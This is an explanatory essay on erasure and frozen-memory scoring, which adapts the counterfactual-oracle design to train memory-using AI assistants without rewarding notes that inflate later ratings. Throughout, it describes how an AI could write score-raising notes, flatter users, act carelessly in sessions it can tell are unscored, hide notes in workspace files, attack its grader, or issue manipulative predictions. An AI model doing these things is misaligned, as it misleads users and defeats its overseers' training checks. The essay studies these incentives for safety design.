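# Scoring an AI system's later sessions as if its memory had been erased or frozen

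## How a note in memory can earn reward in a later session

Erasure scoring and frozen-memory scoring are two proposed ways of training an AI system that keeps a memory between conversations. Such a system can write notes that improve its later work, but it can also write notes that only raise that work's score, and training on the score rewards both. Erasure scoring would score the later work as if the notes were missing, and frozen-memory scoring would score it as if the memory were in a state the notes could not affect, so writing notes to raise the score would earn nothing. The idea descends from the counterfactual oracle, a design for a question-answering system that earns reward only on random occasions when nobody reads its answer. As of October 2026, there seems to be no published experiment testing erasure scoring on a language model with a memory, so much of the case for and against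 it rests on reasoning.

### Sessions, stores and notes

A session is one bounded run of an AI system, such as a conversation or a task. When a session ends, the language model's working text disappears, so the model by itself carries nothing into the next one. Developers get around this with a memory store, which holds text or records that the system writes in one session and can read in later ones. Each item in the store is called a note. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides the operation of a store into forming new entries, merging or discarding old ones, and retrieving those relevant to the current task. Its definition doesn't specify a form, so a plain text file counts as much as a database.

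Memory that persists between sessions is now ordinary in commercial AI products. *Using agent memory*, Anthropic's documentation for developers running agents on Claude models, describes sessions that each start with a fresh context but can include a memory store, which appears as a folder of text documents. The agent reads and edits these with the same tools it uses for other files. They typically hold a user's preferences, a project's conventions and mistakes from earlier runs. The agent can read and write to the store by default, but a developer can attach it as read-only, in which case the file system rejects any new note. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, an announcement from June 2026, describes memory in ChatGPT at the scale of hundreds of millions of users and over several years. A background process reads past chats and writes the memory without waiting for a user to ask.

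### A weekly report

Suppose an assistant prepares a report for the same user every Friday, and the user rates each report as good or not. The assistant has some older notes and can add one more this Friday. The chance of a good rating next Friday depends on which notes it has stored by then. The numbers used in the rest of this discussion are invented.

| In the store next Friday | Chance of a good rating |
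|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40 |
| Older notes only | 0.55 |
| Older notes and a new honest one: "the client wants euros" | 0.70 |
| Older notes and a new score-raising one: "the user never checks totals; sound confident" | 0.80 |

The honest note adds 0.15 over the older notes alone, and the score-raising note adds 0.25. The score-raising note may well be true, in which case a fact-checker reading the store would have no reason to delete it. The harm comes when the system uses the note in next Friday's session. It takes less care with the sums and more with the tone, and the rating goes up while the report gets no better and perhaps gets worse. Nobody could tell this apart from real improvement by looking only at the rating.

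### How later scores reach the choice of a note

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number called the reward, and an algorithm makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the higher-scoring attempts. Notes are hard to score this way because, when the model writes one, there is little evidence of whether it will be useful. Several research groups have therefore built systems that judge notes by how later sessions go.

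Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Remember*, train one model to do two jobs. It first reads a long text in chunks, with one memory-writing session per chunk, and adds, updates or deletes entries in its store as it goes. Then come the question sessions, in which the same model answers questions that it had not seen while it was writing. For each text the procedure runs the whole writing stage 16 times, which yields 16 different stores, and puts the same M questions to every one of them. Each writing session then receives

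reward = λ × (share of its memory commands that were valid) + (1/M) × (sum of the outcomes of the M question sessions),

with λ set to 0.5. To take invented figures, say one store leads to seven right answers out of ten and another to five. Every writing session behind the first store collects 0.7 for outcomes, including any session that saved nothing of use, and every session behind the second collects 0.5. The algorithm compares the totals across all the writing sessions in the update and makes the choices behind the higher ones more probable. Nothing in the formula depends on why the first store did better.

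*Mem-α* (Wang, Takanobu and colleagues, 2025) trains only the agent that writes to memory. The agent works through a series of conversations and edits its memory store, and then a fixed search routine and a frozen language model answer questions from the finished store. Every write action in the series receives the same score for correct answers. Further terms reward well-formed commands, a compact store, and entries that a judge model accepts as valid. Because the search routine and the answering model never change, training can raise the answer score only by changing what the agent writes, which makes this an especially clear example of how reward can depend on memory.

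A model can learn to manage memory from few training examples. *Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) rewards a memory-managing model for single operations. The manager adds, updates or deletes an entry, a frozen answering model then attempts a question, and the manager earns reward if the answer exactly matches the reference. Trained on 152 question-and-answer pairs, the system outperformed the earlier memory systems in the paper's comparison.

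When scoring requires an exact match with a reference answer, a note has few ways to help except by being informative. Scoring is looser for the weekly report and for the open-ended chat system that Ke, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Interactive Memory Learning for Long-Term Conversations*. In that system, one component decides whether to save what the user has just said, and a language model acting as judge gives the decision a provisional score. The decision is then held in a buffer. If a second component retrieves the memory in a later exchange, the judge scores the reply, and a weighted share of that score is credited to the original decision to save. A reply can get a higher score from a judge for more reasons than it can match an answer key, and a higher rating from a real user for more reasons still. Under any of these schemes, the honest note about euros would earn 0.70 on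 average and the score-raising note 0.80. All four projects aim to improve recall, and none set out to look for score-raising notes. They are therefore evidence that a note can earn reward in a later session and that training can use that reward, but not evidence of how often score-raising notes would be rewarded this way.

### An effect is not yet an incentive

A note changes later sessions whether or not anyone trains on them. If the assistant saves "the user never checks totals", it will read that note in next Friday's session and write a different report, which is the normal purpose of memory. Whether training gives the assistant a reason to save the note because of that effect is a separate question.

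Everitt, Carey and colleagues made this distinction exact in *Agent Incentives* (2021). They draw a decision problem as a diagram, with nodes for the system's decision, its reward and other relevant variables, and arrows for causal influence. A system has an instrumental control incentive (a control incentive, for short) over a variable when influencing that variable is a way to raise its reward. They prove that a diagram with a single decision allows such an incentive if and only if one can follow the arrows from the decision, through the variable, to the reward. Their example is a recommendation system whose posts shape a user's opinions, which shape the user's clicks. If the reward is clicks, a path runs through the opinions, so the diagram allows a control incentive over them.

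The theorem is based on a counterfactual test. We set one variable to the value it would have had if the system had decided otherwise, keep everything else as it is under the best policy, and check whether the expected reward changes. If next Friday's rating counts towards the reward for this Friday's note, the best choice is the score-raising note, with an expected reward of 0.80. Replacing the resulting memory store with the one the honest note would have produced lowers the expected reward to 0.70, so the assistant has a control incentive over its own store.

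Now suppose the reward for choosing the note stops at this Friday's rating. The arrows from the note to the store, and from the store to next Friday's report, are all still there. They no longer lead to anything that counts as reward for that choice, and the control incentive is gone. (The converse is weaker. A complete path only makes an incentive possible, and if no note made any difference to the rating there would be a path and no incentive.)

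Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, point out that a system with no incentive to influence a variable may still affect it as a side effect of pursuing something else. An assistant with no incentive to influence next Friday's rating can still note that the user skips the totals, and the chance of a good rating will still be 0.80. Removing the incentive therefore makes the system safe only where such side effects are unlikely to be bad, a condition they call stability. A read-only memory would prevent the side effects, but the assistant would then never learn about the euros.

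### When per-session credit is enough

Some developers, then, need no special score at all. Suppose each session's reward updates only the choices within that session, and suppose the note has no bearing on this Friday's rating, perhaps because the user never sees it. Write π(a) for the probability that the assistant writes note a, and r for the expected rating this Friday, which is the same whichever note it writes. Gradient training pushes the model's parameters, on average, in the direction

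Σₐ ∇π(a) · r = r · ∇ Σₐ π(a) = r · ∇1 = 0.

The notes' probabilities add up to one, so making one note more likely makes another less likely. When every note is followed by the same reward, individual updates still vary at random, but they cancel on average. They no longer cancel if the reward also includes next Friday's rating. If the assistant writes the score-raising note with probability p and the honest one otherwise, the expected later score is 0.70 + 0.10p, so training pushes p upwards. Discounting next week's rating by a factor γ reduces the slope in p to 0.10γ but doesn't change its direction. This example applies a standard property of policy gradients to invented numbers and isn't based on a memory experiment.

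*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) reports an experiment on the same contrast in a toy game. A learner played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round, much like a note that takes some effort to write today and is useful next week. Steady cooperation averages 0 points a round and steady defection averages −½, so cooperating is better in the long run. Learners trained by policy gradient on the current round alone almost never learned to cooperate. In the paper's terms, the incentive to cooperate was present, since cooperating raised performance, but it was hidden from the learner.

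The next experiment kept the short-sighted learner but added an outer loop of population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and at intervals replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Learners that happened to cooperate with their future selves scored higher, so they were kept and copied, and large populations often ended up cooperating. Selection between learners had revealed the incentive even though each learner's own updates were as short-sighted as before.

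The same thing can happen with the weekly report in a more ordinary setup. Suppose a developer gives strict per-session credit and then tests two system prompts. The first tends to produce notes like the one about euros, and the second tends to produce notes like the one about totals. Each prompt is tested on a thousand second-week reports. The first gets about 700 good ratings and the second about 800, so the developer ships the second. The result would be the same if the developer used such a tally to choose between trained versions of the model, or if a maintenance script deleted notes that preceded bad ratings.

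Companies judge memory systems by later results. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes the feature as "optimized against internal benchmarks" for agents that improve across sessions, which only later sessions can show. The announcement does not explain the benchmarks or the method, so it is unclear how much room they leave for notes that raise scores. OpenAI compares three generations of ChatGPT's memory by how well later replies use what the user said before. Choosing a system by those figures also selects on later results. This is fairly benign because the tests check for particular facts, preferences and dates, and a careful developer would worry more about selection on user satisfaction.

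Even without an outer loop, training can credit an action with reward that an earlier action produced. Krueger and colleagues ran Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of the reward that follows each action, on a game with two moves, cooperate and defect. They gave future rewards a weight of zero, so it should have learned to defect, but in three of five runs it kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Their explanation is that a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, so it is already receiving the benefit of the earlier move, and the estimate credits that benefit to the present one. An assistant that habitually writes score-raising notes would likewise begin most sessions with such notes already in its store, and this type of training method could credit their benefit to the act of writing another. This extrapolates from a simple game and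 would need checking on a language model.

Krueger and colleagues' remedy for the game was context swapping, which rotates learners between copies of the environment so that when one learner gives up reward now for more later, another learner receives the later reward. This reduced cooperation to near the baseline in most settings but did not work well in their larger simulation of a news recommender. Random erasure and frozen memory instead change the later score itself, so that neither gradient updates nor a developer comparing scores can favour a note for its effect on the rating.

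## The counterfactual oracle and its random erasures

Random erasure comes from work on oracles, which are simpler than an assistant with a memory. In the AI safety literature, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. It can affect the world only through its answers, but an answer can still cause the outcome it predicts. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an oracle that predicts that a company's shares will be worthless in a week. If enough people trust the oracle, the prediction may bankrupt the company, and the oracle then earns full reward for being right. The score-raising note in the weekly report earns its reward in much the same way.

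Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, set out to remove this incentive under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Their oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and maximises reward. At least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it from confinement, which would bring it the highest possible reward, so it will give such an answer. If developers switched the oracle off after every answer, before anyone read it, it would gain nothing by manipulating people, but it would also have no reason to answer well. The counterfactual oracle is designed to give it that reason without making its reward depend on how readers respond.

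### From question to reward

An episode is one run of the oracle, usually a single question with its answer. It goes like this:

1. People ask about some measurable quantity F, such as a company's share price in three months, and the oracle gives an answer o.
2. A random event E, which has a small probability, either happens or doesn't.
3. If E happens, nobody ever sees the answer. This is an erasure. An automatic system stores the answer, waits for the outcome, records F from a source chosen in advance, and gives the oracle a score S(F, o).
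4. If E doesn't happen, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

In one line, the reward is

R′ = I_E · S(F, o),

where I_E equals 1 if E happens and 0 if it doesn't. Most of the time people get an answer they can use, for which the oracle earns nothing. Once in a while the oracle earns something for an answer that nobody uses.

The design works only for questions that the automatic system can settle without anyone reading the oracle's answer. If people ask whether a medical treatment works, someone has to test the treatment even in episodes where the answer is erased, or the oracle has no incentive to be accurate. Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn against asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure. A different form of this problem arises when a system has many sessions.

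### Why the best answer ignores its readers

The score has to reward honest estimates. A proper scoring rule is a function S(F, o) whose expected value is highest when the answer o equals the expected value of F, written 𝔼(F). Any strictly convex, differentiable function g (one whose graph curves upwards throughout) yields such a rule:

S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) · g′(o).

Armstrong and O'Rourke take this result from the statistics literature without a proof, but the proof is short. Let m be 𝔼(F). The expected score of answering o is g(o) + (m − o) · g′(o), which is the height at m of the tangent line to g at o. A strictly convex curve lies above each of its tangent lines except where they touch, so the expected score equals g(m) when o = m and is lower for any other o.

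With g(o) = o², the rule becomes F² − (F − o)². The oracle can't affect F² in an erased episode, so developers can drop that term and penalise the squared error. Suppose a profit is equally likely to be 4 or 8. The expected squared error is 4 if the oracle answers 6 and 8 if it answers 8, so it does best to report the average.

Now put the random event back in. If E has probability ε, the expected reward for answering o is

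ε · 𝔼[S(F, o) | E] + (1 − ε) · 0.

The factor ε is the same for every answer, so the oracle should choose whichever o gives the best expected score in erased episodes. Nobody reads o in those episodes, so o has no effect on F, and 𝔼(F | E, o) = 𝔼(F | E) for every o. Since S is a proper scoring rule, the best answer is

o = 𝔼(F | E),

the expected outcome if nobody reads the answer. The answer that would talk its way out of confinement has lost its appeal, because it earns zero when people read it and a poor score when they don't.

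The proof assumes that the oracle can't influence the draw. With a squared-error penalty, every erased answer scores zero or less, so an oracle that could influence the draw would do best to prevent erasures.

### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate the design with a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. It takes one of 26 fictional companies as input and predicts that company's profit. If nobody reads the prediction, company number i makes a profit of 26 − i, so the profits run from 25 down to 0. If people do read it, investors and customers react, and the profit becomes 70 per cent of what it would have been if nobody had read the prediction, plus 60 per cent of the prediction.

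Take the company that would make 6 if left alone. When the network predicts 6 and people read this, the profit is 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The paper stops at that figure, but its rule also tells us which prediction would have come true. That prediction p has to satisfy

p = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6p,

which gives p = 10.5. A network that learned from the profits that follow published predictions would drift towards this number. A prediction of 6 leads to a profit of 7.8, a prediction of 7.8 leads to 8.88, a prediction of 8.88 leads to about 9.53, and so on up to 10.5. The counterfactual oracle doesn't drift, because it learns only from the erased episodes and gets no feedback at all from the others.

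During training, the network's mean squared error went to zero in the erased episodes but not in the episodes where people read the prediction. This is expected, because even a perfect counterfactual oracle's prediction differs from the profit after publication by 30 per cent of the unaided profit. Under the paper's rule, that gives a mean squared error of about 19 if people ask about all 26 companies equally often, though the paper doesn't report this figure. The experiment shows clearly what a counterfactual oracle computes, but it provides little evidence about safety, since the network could not plan and the public's reaction was a fixed formula.

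The number 6 may also not be what a reader wants, because once an investor has read it, the profit will be 7.8. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) objects more generally that once someone has read the answer, the premise that nobody reads it is false, so the answer describes the wrong world. This matters a lot for a share price, but not for tomorrow's rainfall, which no prediction can change.

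An alternative to the counterfactual oracle is to ask for a prediction that will still hold after people have read it, but several predictions may pass that test. Heitzig imagines a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed. If the oracle announces 0.1, the probability becomes 0.1. The same is true of 0.9 and, precariously, of 0.8. An oracle that picks one of these values is deciding what happens to her company. Heitzig would have it report a set of values, chosen by a rule that people lay down in advance. The counterfactual oracle avoids the choice more simply, since 𝔼(F | E) has only one value, but its answer is about a world where nobody asked for advice.

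### The same design as a causal diagram

In a causal diagram of an ordinary oracle, arrows run from the answer through the state of the world to the reward, so the diagram allows a control incentive over the world. The answer affects the world because people read it, and the world affects the reward because it determines whether the answer was correct. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) draws the counterfactual oracle as two variants of this diagram, with a biased coin to choose between them.

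In read mode, people read the answer and the reward is always zero, so no arrow leads into the reward. The answer still changes the world, but the oracle gains nothing from this. In reward mode, a machine compares the answer with the truth and gives a reward of 1 or −1. The arrows into the reward remain, so the oracle would benefit if the world changed to match its answer. But nobody reads the answer, so there is no arrow from the answer to the world. Whichever mode the coin toss selects, the path from the answer through the world to the reward is broken, so the oracle has no control incentive over the world.

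*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks* represents the goal of the design in a diagram called a twin network. The diagram contains an actual copy of the world, in which people read the answer, and a counterfactual copy, in which nobody does. The reward depends on the answer and the counterfactual copy, so the answer's effects on the actual world never reach the reward. Everitt and colleagues expected this type of solution to work for incentive problems in many other contexts. One would be scoring a later session as if certain notes were missing, with next Friday's session replacing the world and the note replacing the answer.

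Developers who use a twin network still need a way to find out what happens in the counterfactual copy. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, proposes an oracle that needs no real erasures, because it plans inside a learned model in which people always see a blank screen. But real people never see a blank screen, so the system has no records from which to learn what they would do if they did. Holtman describes the original design's random erasures as a special type of exploration that solves this problem, and suggests that records of people reading answers to unrelated questions might partly replace these erasures.

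*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a related problem with questions that only stipulate that the AI's output has no influence. If the stipulated scenario contradicts the training data, probabilities conditional on it are undefined, and any answer could pass as valid. Real erasures avoid this problem because they give E a probability above zero, so 𝔼(F | E) is an average over things that actually happen.

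### Erasure as a random choice of training cases

In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes the design in the more familiar terms of ordinary machine learning. Developers usually collect and label data, train a system on it, and deploy the system. But the data can go out of date or contain accidental patterns that don't hold after deployment. Christiano proposes letting the system respond to cases as they arrive, then choosing a few at random, labeling them, and continuing to train the system on them.

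Wei Dai (2019) pointed out in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* that the two setups in the title are the same, because erasing an answer just means selecting that episode for training. Dai adds two conditions. First, the correct label must come from a process that the oracle's answer can't influence. People may look at the question while producing the label, but the answer must stay sealed until the comparison. Second, training must never stop, so that the oracle can adjust as the world changes, although it may perform badly while adjusting.

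The benefit of choosing at random, and choosing late, is a guarantee. As long as the learner can't predict the draw, Christiano writes, "there can't be any noticeable difference between the training and test data". He gives the argument in words, but it is easy to put in symbols. Let x be everything the system can observe when it answers, and let o be its answer. If the draw is independent of both, then

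P(x, o | E) = P(x, o | not E).

When the system answers, it doesn't know whether that answer will be scored, so it can't save its effort for the ones that will be. The answers that people read therefore come from the same distribution as the answers that the grader scores. If 2 per cent of the scored answers are careless, about 2 per cent of the others will be too.

The guarantee covers the system's behaviour but not the effects of that behaviour. In the example of the 26 companies, the network made the same predictions in both kinds of episode, but its errors differed because only the published predictions affected the companies' profits.

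The guarantee also fails if the system can predict whether an answer will be erased. For example, developers might naturally decide never to erase answers to urgent questions. The system can see that a question is urgent, so the scored cases would no longer show how it handles urgent ones. Even if the draw is perfect, the guarantee is statistical. When a question comes up only once, there is a probability of 1 − ε that its answer goes to a reader without being scored. Rare erasures also make learning slow.

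### Can the oracle attack its grader?

The proof treats the score as a mathematical function of F and o, but in practice some machine has to calculate it. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, raised this in reply to Wei Dai's post. He argued that the grader is a physical system in the same world as the oracle, and that the oracle's predictions can affect it. Trying to make the grader very hard to hack would have the same weakness as any attempt to confine a dangerous AI, because "you're still running a system that is looking for ways to hurt you".

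Dai replied that a grader can be extremely simple. It can hold the answer in a memory buffer, with almost no processing, and then measure the distance between the answer and an independently produced label. Dai argued that this surely leaves much less to attack than a person who reads the answer and rates it. Christiano instead replied that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network in small steps that reduce its error, would not optimise for hacking the grader. A trained system might still do so, but in his view that is a problem of inner alignment, the question of whether a trained system actually pursues the objective it was trained on.

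Dai then worked through what this would require and became less confident. A system that tries to make its answer close to the true label behaves identically to one that tries to make the grader report a small error in every training episode where nobody hacks the grader, so a developer can't tell them apart by their scores. Even the first system, which sounds preferable, could reduce its error by changing the label if it ever found a way out of its confinement. Dai concluded that developers need a system that minimises its error while acting as if it had no influence on the label, even when it has some. He called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent" and doubted whether training could be relied on to find it.

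Turner's point seems right as a criticism of the proof, which assumes that nobody can tamper with the grader. Dai's first reply also holds for present purposes, since a simple grader with sealed answers removes the easiest ways to cheat. The reply is weaker for systems like the weekly-report assistant, where a person gives the rating and no distance formula could replace that person.

### Would training produce a system that cares about one episode?

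The design also assumes that the oracle maximizes only its reward in the current episode. If it also optimizes for reward in later episodes, it may use an answer that people read to improve its position in those episodes, and a reward of zero in the current one won't prevent this.

The discussion under Wei Dai's post was about when training would produce such a system. One commenter, Ofer, described a learning algorithm that scrambles a model's parameters whenever the model fails an episode and otherwise leaves them alone. Over a long enough run, the surviving model will be one that ensures success in all its future episodes, although the algorithm looks only at the current one. Dai noted that gradient descent shouldn't behave like this, because it moves away from parameters that sacrifice the current episode for later ones, and Ofer agreed. Christiano said that most algorithms in common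 use are known to optimise reward per episode, at least roughly. Krueger and colleagues' Q-learning agents kept cooperating with their future selves when they should have learned not to, which suggests that departures from per-episode optimisation deserve some attention.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, thought that the problem could arise even under standard training. He argued that a system that cares about the future in general may be simpler, or easier to find in training, than one that cares only about the current episode. He thought this was most likely where the boundary between episodes is messy, so that a system's actions in one episode can affect what it does in the next. Dai wasn't persuaded in the case of an oracle, which just gives an answer and stops. Hubinger's argument is stronger for an assistant that writes notes to itself, because those notes are meant to affect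 what it does in later episodes.

Wei Dai also listed problems that would remain even if the oracle cared only about the current episode. For instance, it might predict that a hostile AI or government will one day control its reward, and start giving answers that benefit that party. For reasons like this, he thought it was wrong or misleading for Armstrong and O'Rourke to call their designs both safe and useful.

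A more recent attempt to answer the inner alignment worry comes from Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and nothing that happens after someone uses its predictions may serve as a training signal. Developers may not even choose between saved versions of the model by how well they did after deployment, which would close the route by which selection between learners revealed a hidden incentive in Krueger and colleagues' experiment. To cause serious harm, they argue, a predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. They prove that, under certain conditions, the probability of training such a predictor is at most

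C × R,

where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any given level of training error, and C is a limit on how much training can increase that share.

The smaller those two numbers are, the more reassuring the theorem is. Bengio and colleagues argue that they should be small, because coordinated errors are rare among all possible errors and nothing in the training favors them. That argument is based on plausibility, not proof, and part of their design exists only as a list of requirements. Their predictor also carries no state from one question to the next, which they count as a safeguard because it makes it harder to pursue a plan over several questions. An assistant with a memory store lacks that safeguard.

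## Erasing memory before a later session

When an assistant writes notes to itself, one of its later sessions reads them, as a human reads the oracle's output. A developer can stop that session's rating from rewarding the notes by counting a later session towards training only if it ran without the notes. Armstrong and O'Rourke did much the same for the oracle. The version below adapts their design and is not a published procedure.

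### The procedure

Suppose a small program outside the assistant's reach, the scheduler, controls access to the store.

1. Session 1 runs this Friday with live memory, meaning the store as it really stands, with all the assistant's own notes in it. The assistant prepares the report, writes a note if it chooses to, and stops.
2. The scheduler then makes the erasure draw, a random choice that the assistant can't predict. With probability ε, the erasure rate, it selects next Friday's session.
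3. If it selects session 2, it hides the store before the session starts. The assistant prepares the report with an empty memory, the user rates the report, and the rating goes into training. The scheduler then restores the store.
4. If it doesn't select session 2, the session runs with live memory. The user may still rate the report, but the rating stays out of training, and no developer uses it to choose between versions of the system.
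5. The scheduler makes a fresh draw for session 3, and so on.

With the invented figures for the weekly report, next Friday looks like this:

| New note written this Friday | Chance of a good rating with live memory | Chance of a good rating with the store hidden |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| "The client wants euros" | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| "The user never checks totals; sound confident" | 0.80 | 0.40 |

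Only the last column counts towards training. Whichever note the assistant writes, its expected reward from next Friday is

ε × 0.40 + (1 − ε) × 0 = 0.40ε.

At an erasure rate of 0.1, that is 0.04 for every row, so training no longer favours the score-raising note over the honest one. The outer loop doesn't favour it either, because a developer who compares the two system prompts on a thousand erased reports each would see about 400 good ratings for both, assuming the prompts differ only in the notes they produce.

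As with the oracle, the note no longer affects the reward in either kind of week, so the assistant has no control incentive over its own store. Here, "severing" means arranging the scoring so that no later score depends on a given note. Later scores no longer depend on the honest note either, so training has to teach the assistant to record the euros in some other way.

### Why hide the store instead of deleting it?

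Deleting the store would produce the same score, 0.40, but would harm the user much more than hiding it, which leads to only one poor report. With weekly reports and an erasure rate of 0.1, a store would last ten weeks on average before the assistant had to learn about the euros again. Stores would therefore rarely build up the long memory the developer wanted to offer in normal use. If an assistant did come to care about later weeks, it would also lose more from a permanent deletion than from a one-week gap, so it would have more reason to keep copies of its notes elsewhere.

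Deleting a memory doesn't reliably remove its information. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, read the code of mem0, an open-source memory layer, and found that its delete operation writes the deleted memory's text to a history table. To hide a store, a developer only has to make sure that nothing reads it during the session.

The tools for this already exist. Anthropic's memory stores keep a permanent version of every change and let a developer recover an earlier state. Memory can also be hidden from an agent while the system keeps writing it. *Can LLM Agents Learn to Test?* (2026) describes an agent that tests mobile apps and has several layers of memory. In one experiment, the component that writes summaries kept running, but the agent could no longer retrieve the results. The agent passed all 12 runs with its full memory and none with no explicit memory. The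 12 runs repeated only four tasks, and the purpose was to measure what memory contributes, not to train on the runs without it, but the experiment is a useful precedent for step 3.

An assistant that can't see its old notes may record the euros a second time or contradict an older entry. The scheduler can put notes from an erased session in a separate folder and merge them later. The merged notes still can't affect reward, because any later session that counts toward reward will run without them too.

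### A hidden output and a missing input

The oracle procedure does not carry over perfectly to memory, and nobody seems to have published an analysis of this mismatch. The argument below comes from comparing the two procedures, not from an experiment.

Erasure removes an oracle's output after the oracle has answered, so the oracle cannot notice it. Similarly, the assistant cannot notice a memory erasure during this Friday's session, because the scheduler makes its draw only after the assistant has written its note and the session has ended. But the scored session is next Friday's, and the erasure removes one of that session's inputs, so the assistant can see in that session that its memory is empty.

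This limits the guarantee in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* to the choice of note. The notes that come before scored sessions are still a fair sample of all the notes. But next Friday's session always starts with an empty store if the scheduler has selected it. If the scheduler hasn't selected it, a long-time user's store will almost never be empty. Because selected and unselected sessions start from different inputs, good behaviour in selected sessions doesn't guarantee good behaviour in the others.

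Suppose the assistant checks the totals when its memory is empty but skips them when it finds notes. It would get the same training scores as an assistant that always checks. Training would neither reward nor correct this carelessness, because live sessions earn no score either way. What the assistant does when it finds notes depends on how well the habits it learned with an empty memory carry over. Unlike an oracle's scored answers, the scored sessions therefore can't show the developer how often the assistant is careless in live ones.

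An empty store doesn't prove that the assistant's memory was erased, because new users have empty stores too. Suppose 5 sessions in every 100 come from new users and the scheduler erases the memory in a tenth of the other 95. An empty store then means an erasure about two times in three. But a store full of the assistant's own notes shows for certain that the session won't be scored, because the procedure never scores sessions with live memory. The developer can't fix this by scoring a few of those sessions, since that would restore the reward for writing score-raising notes. The way the system presents its memory may also reveal the erasure. Anthropic's platform gives the agent a description of what its store contains, so the developer would have to withhold that description along with the notes. Otherwise the agent could see that a store described as containing "client preferences" is empty.

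The two methods also differ in what is scored. An oracle's erased answer is still scored, so the oracle has a reason to make it accurate. A note hidden by the scheduler is not scored, and the reward depends on a report written without it. Erasing memory removes the reward for acting a week earlier to raise the later score, but the user still reads the report, so the assistant can gain by flattering the user or sounding surer than it should during the scored session.

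### What the scheduler also has to hide

A note goes unrewarded only if its content can't reach the scored session another way. The user might carry it there. This Friday's report might end with the line "for next week: a one-page summary works best, without a table of totals", and the user might paste that report into next week's request. Something similar happens with oracles. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes expect people who don't get an answer to ask again, perhaps in other words. Because the answers to related questions are connected, the new answers reveal information about the hidden one, so the training signal comes from a world that the oracle did influence.

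If the content leaks into a fraction q of erased sessions, and the score-raising note then raises the chance of a good rating by d more than the honest note does, its advantage is q × d per scored session. For example, if the user pastes in the old report one week in five and d is 0.10, the advantage is 0.02, compared with 0.10 when later scores counted in full. But the procedure has removed every other effect of later scores on the choice between the two notes, so over enough sessions even a small leak can determine which one the assistant learns to write.

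Files are harder to deal with than the user's recollection, because an assistant's work consists of files. The published work closest to erasure scoring is *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained agents on long tasks, such as repairing software, in which the model's working text fills up and a fresh context replaces it. The agents keep their memory as ordinary files in the workspace. To test whether the content of those files mattered, the researchers blanked them at the first replacement, and average success fell by 14.1 percentage points. Swapping in notes from a task that didn't match lowered it by 11.5 points. Erasure scoring uses the same intervention, but to score later sessions rather than as a diagnosis within a single task. Blanking the memory files left the rest of the workspace alone, so anything the agent had written as a comment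 in the code would have survived.

In that kind of workspace, hiding the memory folder would give the agent a reason to write elsewhere, because a note in a spreadsheet comment or a scheduled email can still raise next week's score. Training could then move score-raising notes out of the one place where a developer would think to look for them. Rolling back the whole workspace would prevent this, but the user needs last week's spreadsheet. The timing of the draw also matters most in this kind of workspace. An assistant that knew which Fridays counted could save its spreadsheet comments for those weeks, whereas a note in the hidden folder wouldn't raise the score even if the assistant could predict the draw.

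A note can also survive in the model's weights. If a developer trains the model on this Friday's transcript, next Friday's model may sound a little more confident even with an empty store. Luo and colleagues' training loop passes updated weights to later episodes, as is normal in reinforcement learning. A single note among thousands of transcripts will barely change a large model, so this seems a minor concern for one user's report. It becomes more serious if the developer fine-tunes a separate model for each user, or if the same kind of note appears in many sessions. Keeping the weights fixed between the note and the scored session would prevent this.

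Ameur and colleagues reach nearly the same list while working on a different problem, permanently deleting personal data. They identify three limits that no storage scheme can remove: information already in the weights, information repeated in other sources, and information someone copied out of the system before the deletion.

### When another copy still has its memory

Armstrong and O'Rourke warned people not to respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle. If they do, the first oracle will predict 𝔼(F | E₁), the outcome if only its own answer is erased, when people want 𝔼(F | E₁, E₂), the outcome if both answers are erased. A commenter under Wei Dai's post described how a similar problem could arise without a careless user. In the commenter's example, several groups each build a counterfactual oracle for the stock market and make their own draws. When one oracle's answer is erased,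 the others' answers are still public, so the oracles learn from one another and end up making manipulative predictions.

The commenter had no worked example, but the fictional companies from Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment can supply one. Take the company that makes a profit of 6 if nobody reads a prediction, and 4.2 plus 0.6 times the prediction if people do read one. Give two oracles separate draws with an erasure rate of 0.1. When the first oracle's answer disappears, people read the second one's nine times out of ten. If both oracles settle on the same prediction p, it has to satisfy

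p = 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × (4.2 + 0.6p),

which gives a p of about 9.5. A single counterfactual oracle would answer 6, and the prediction that makes itself come true is 10.5. Adding a second oracle has undone most of the benefit of the design, although each oracle follows its rules to the letter. Rubi and Johannes make the general point that a group of oracles hardly changes when it loses one member, so an oracle whose answer alone disappears is little better than one whose answer people always read.

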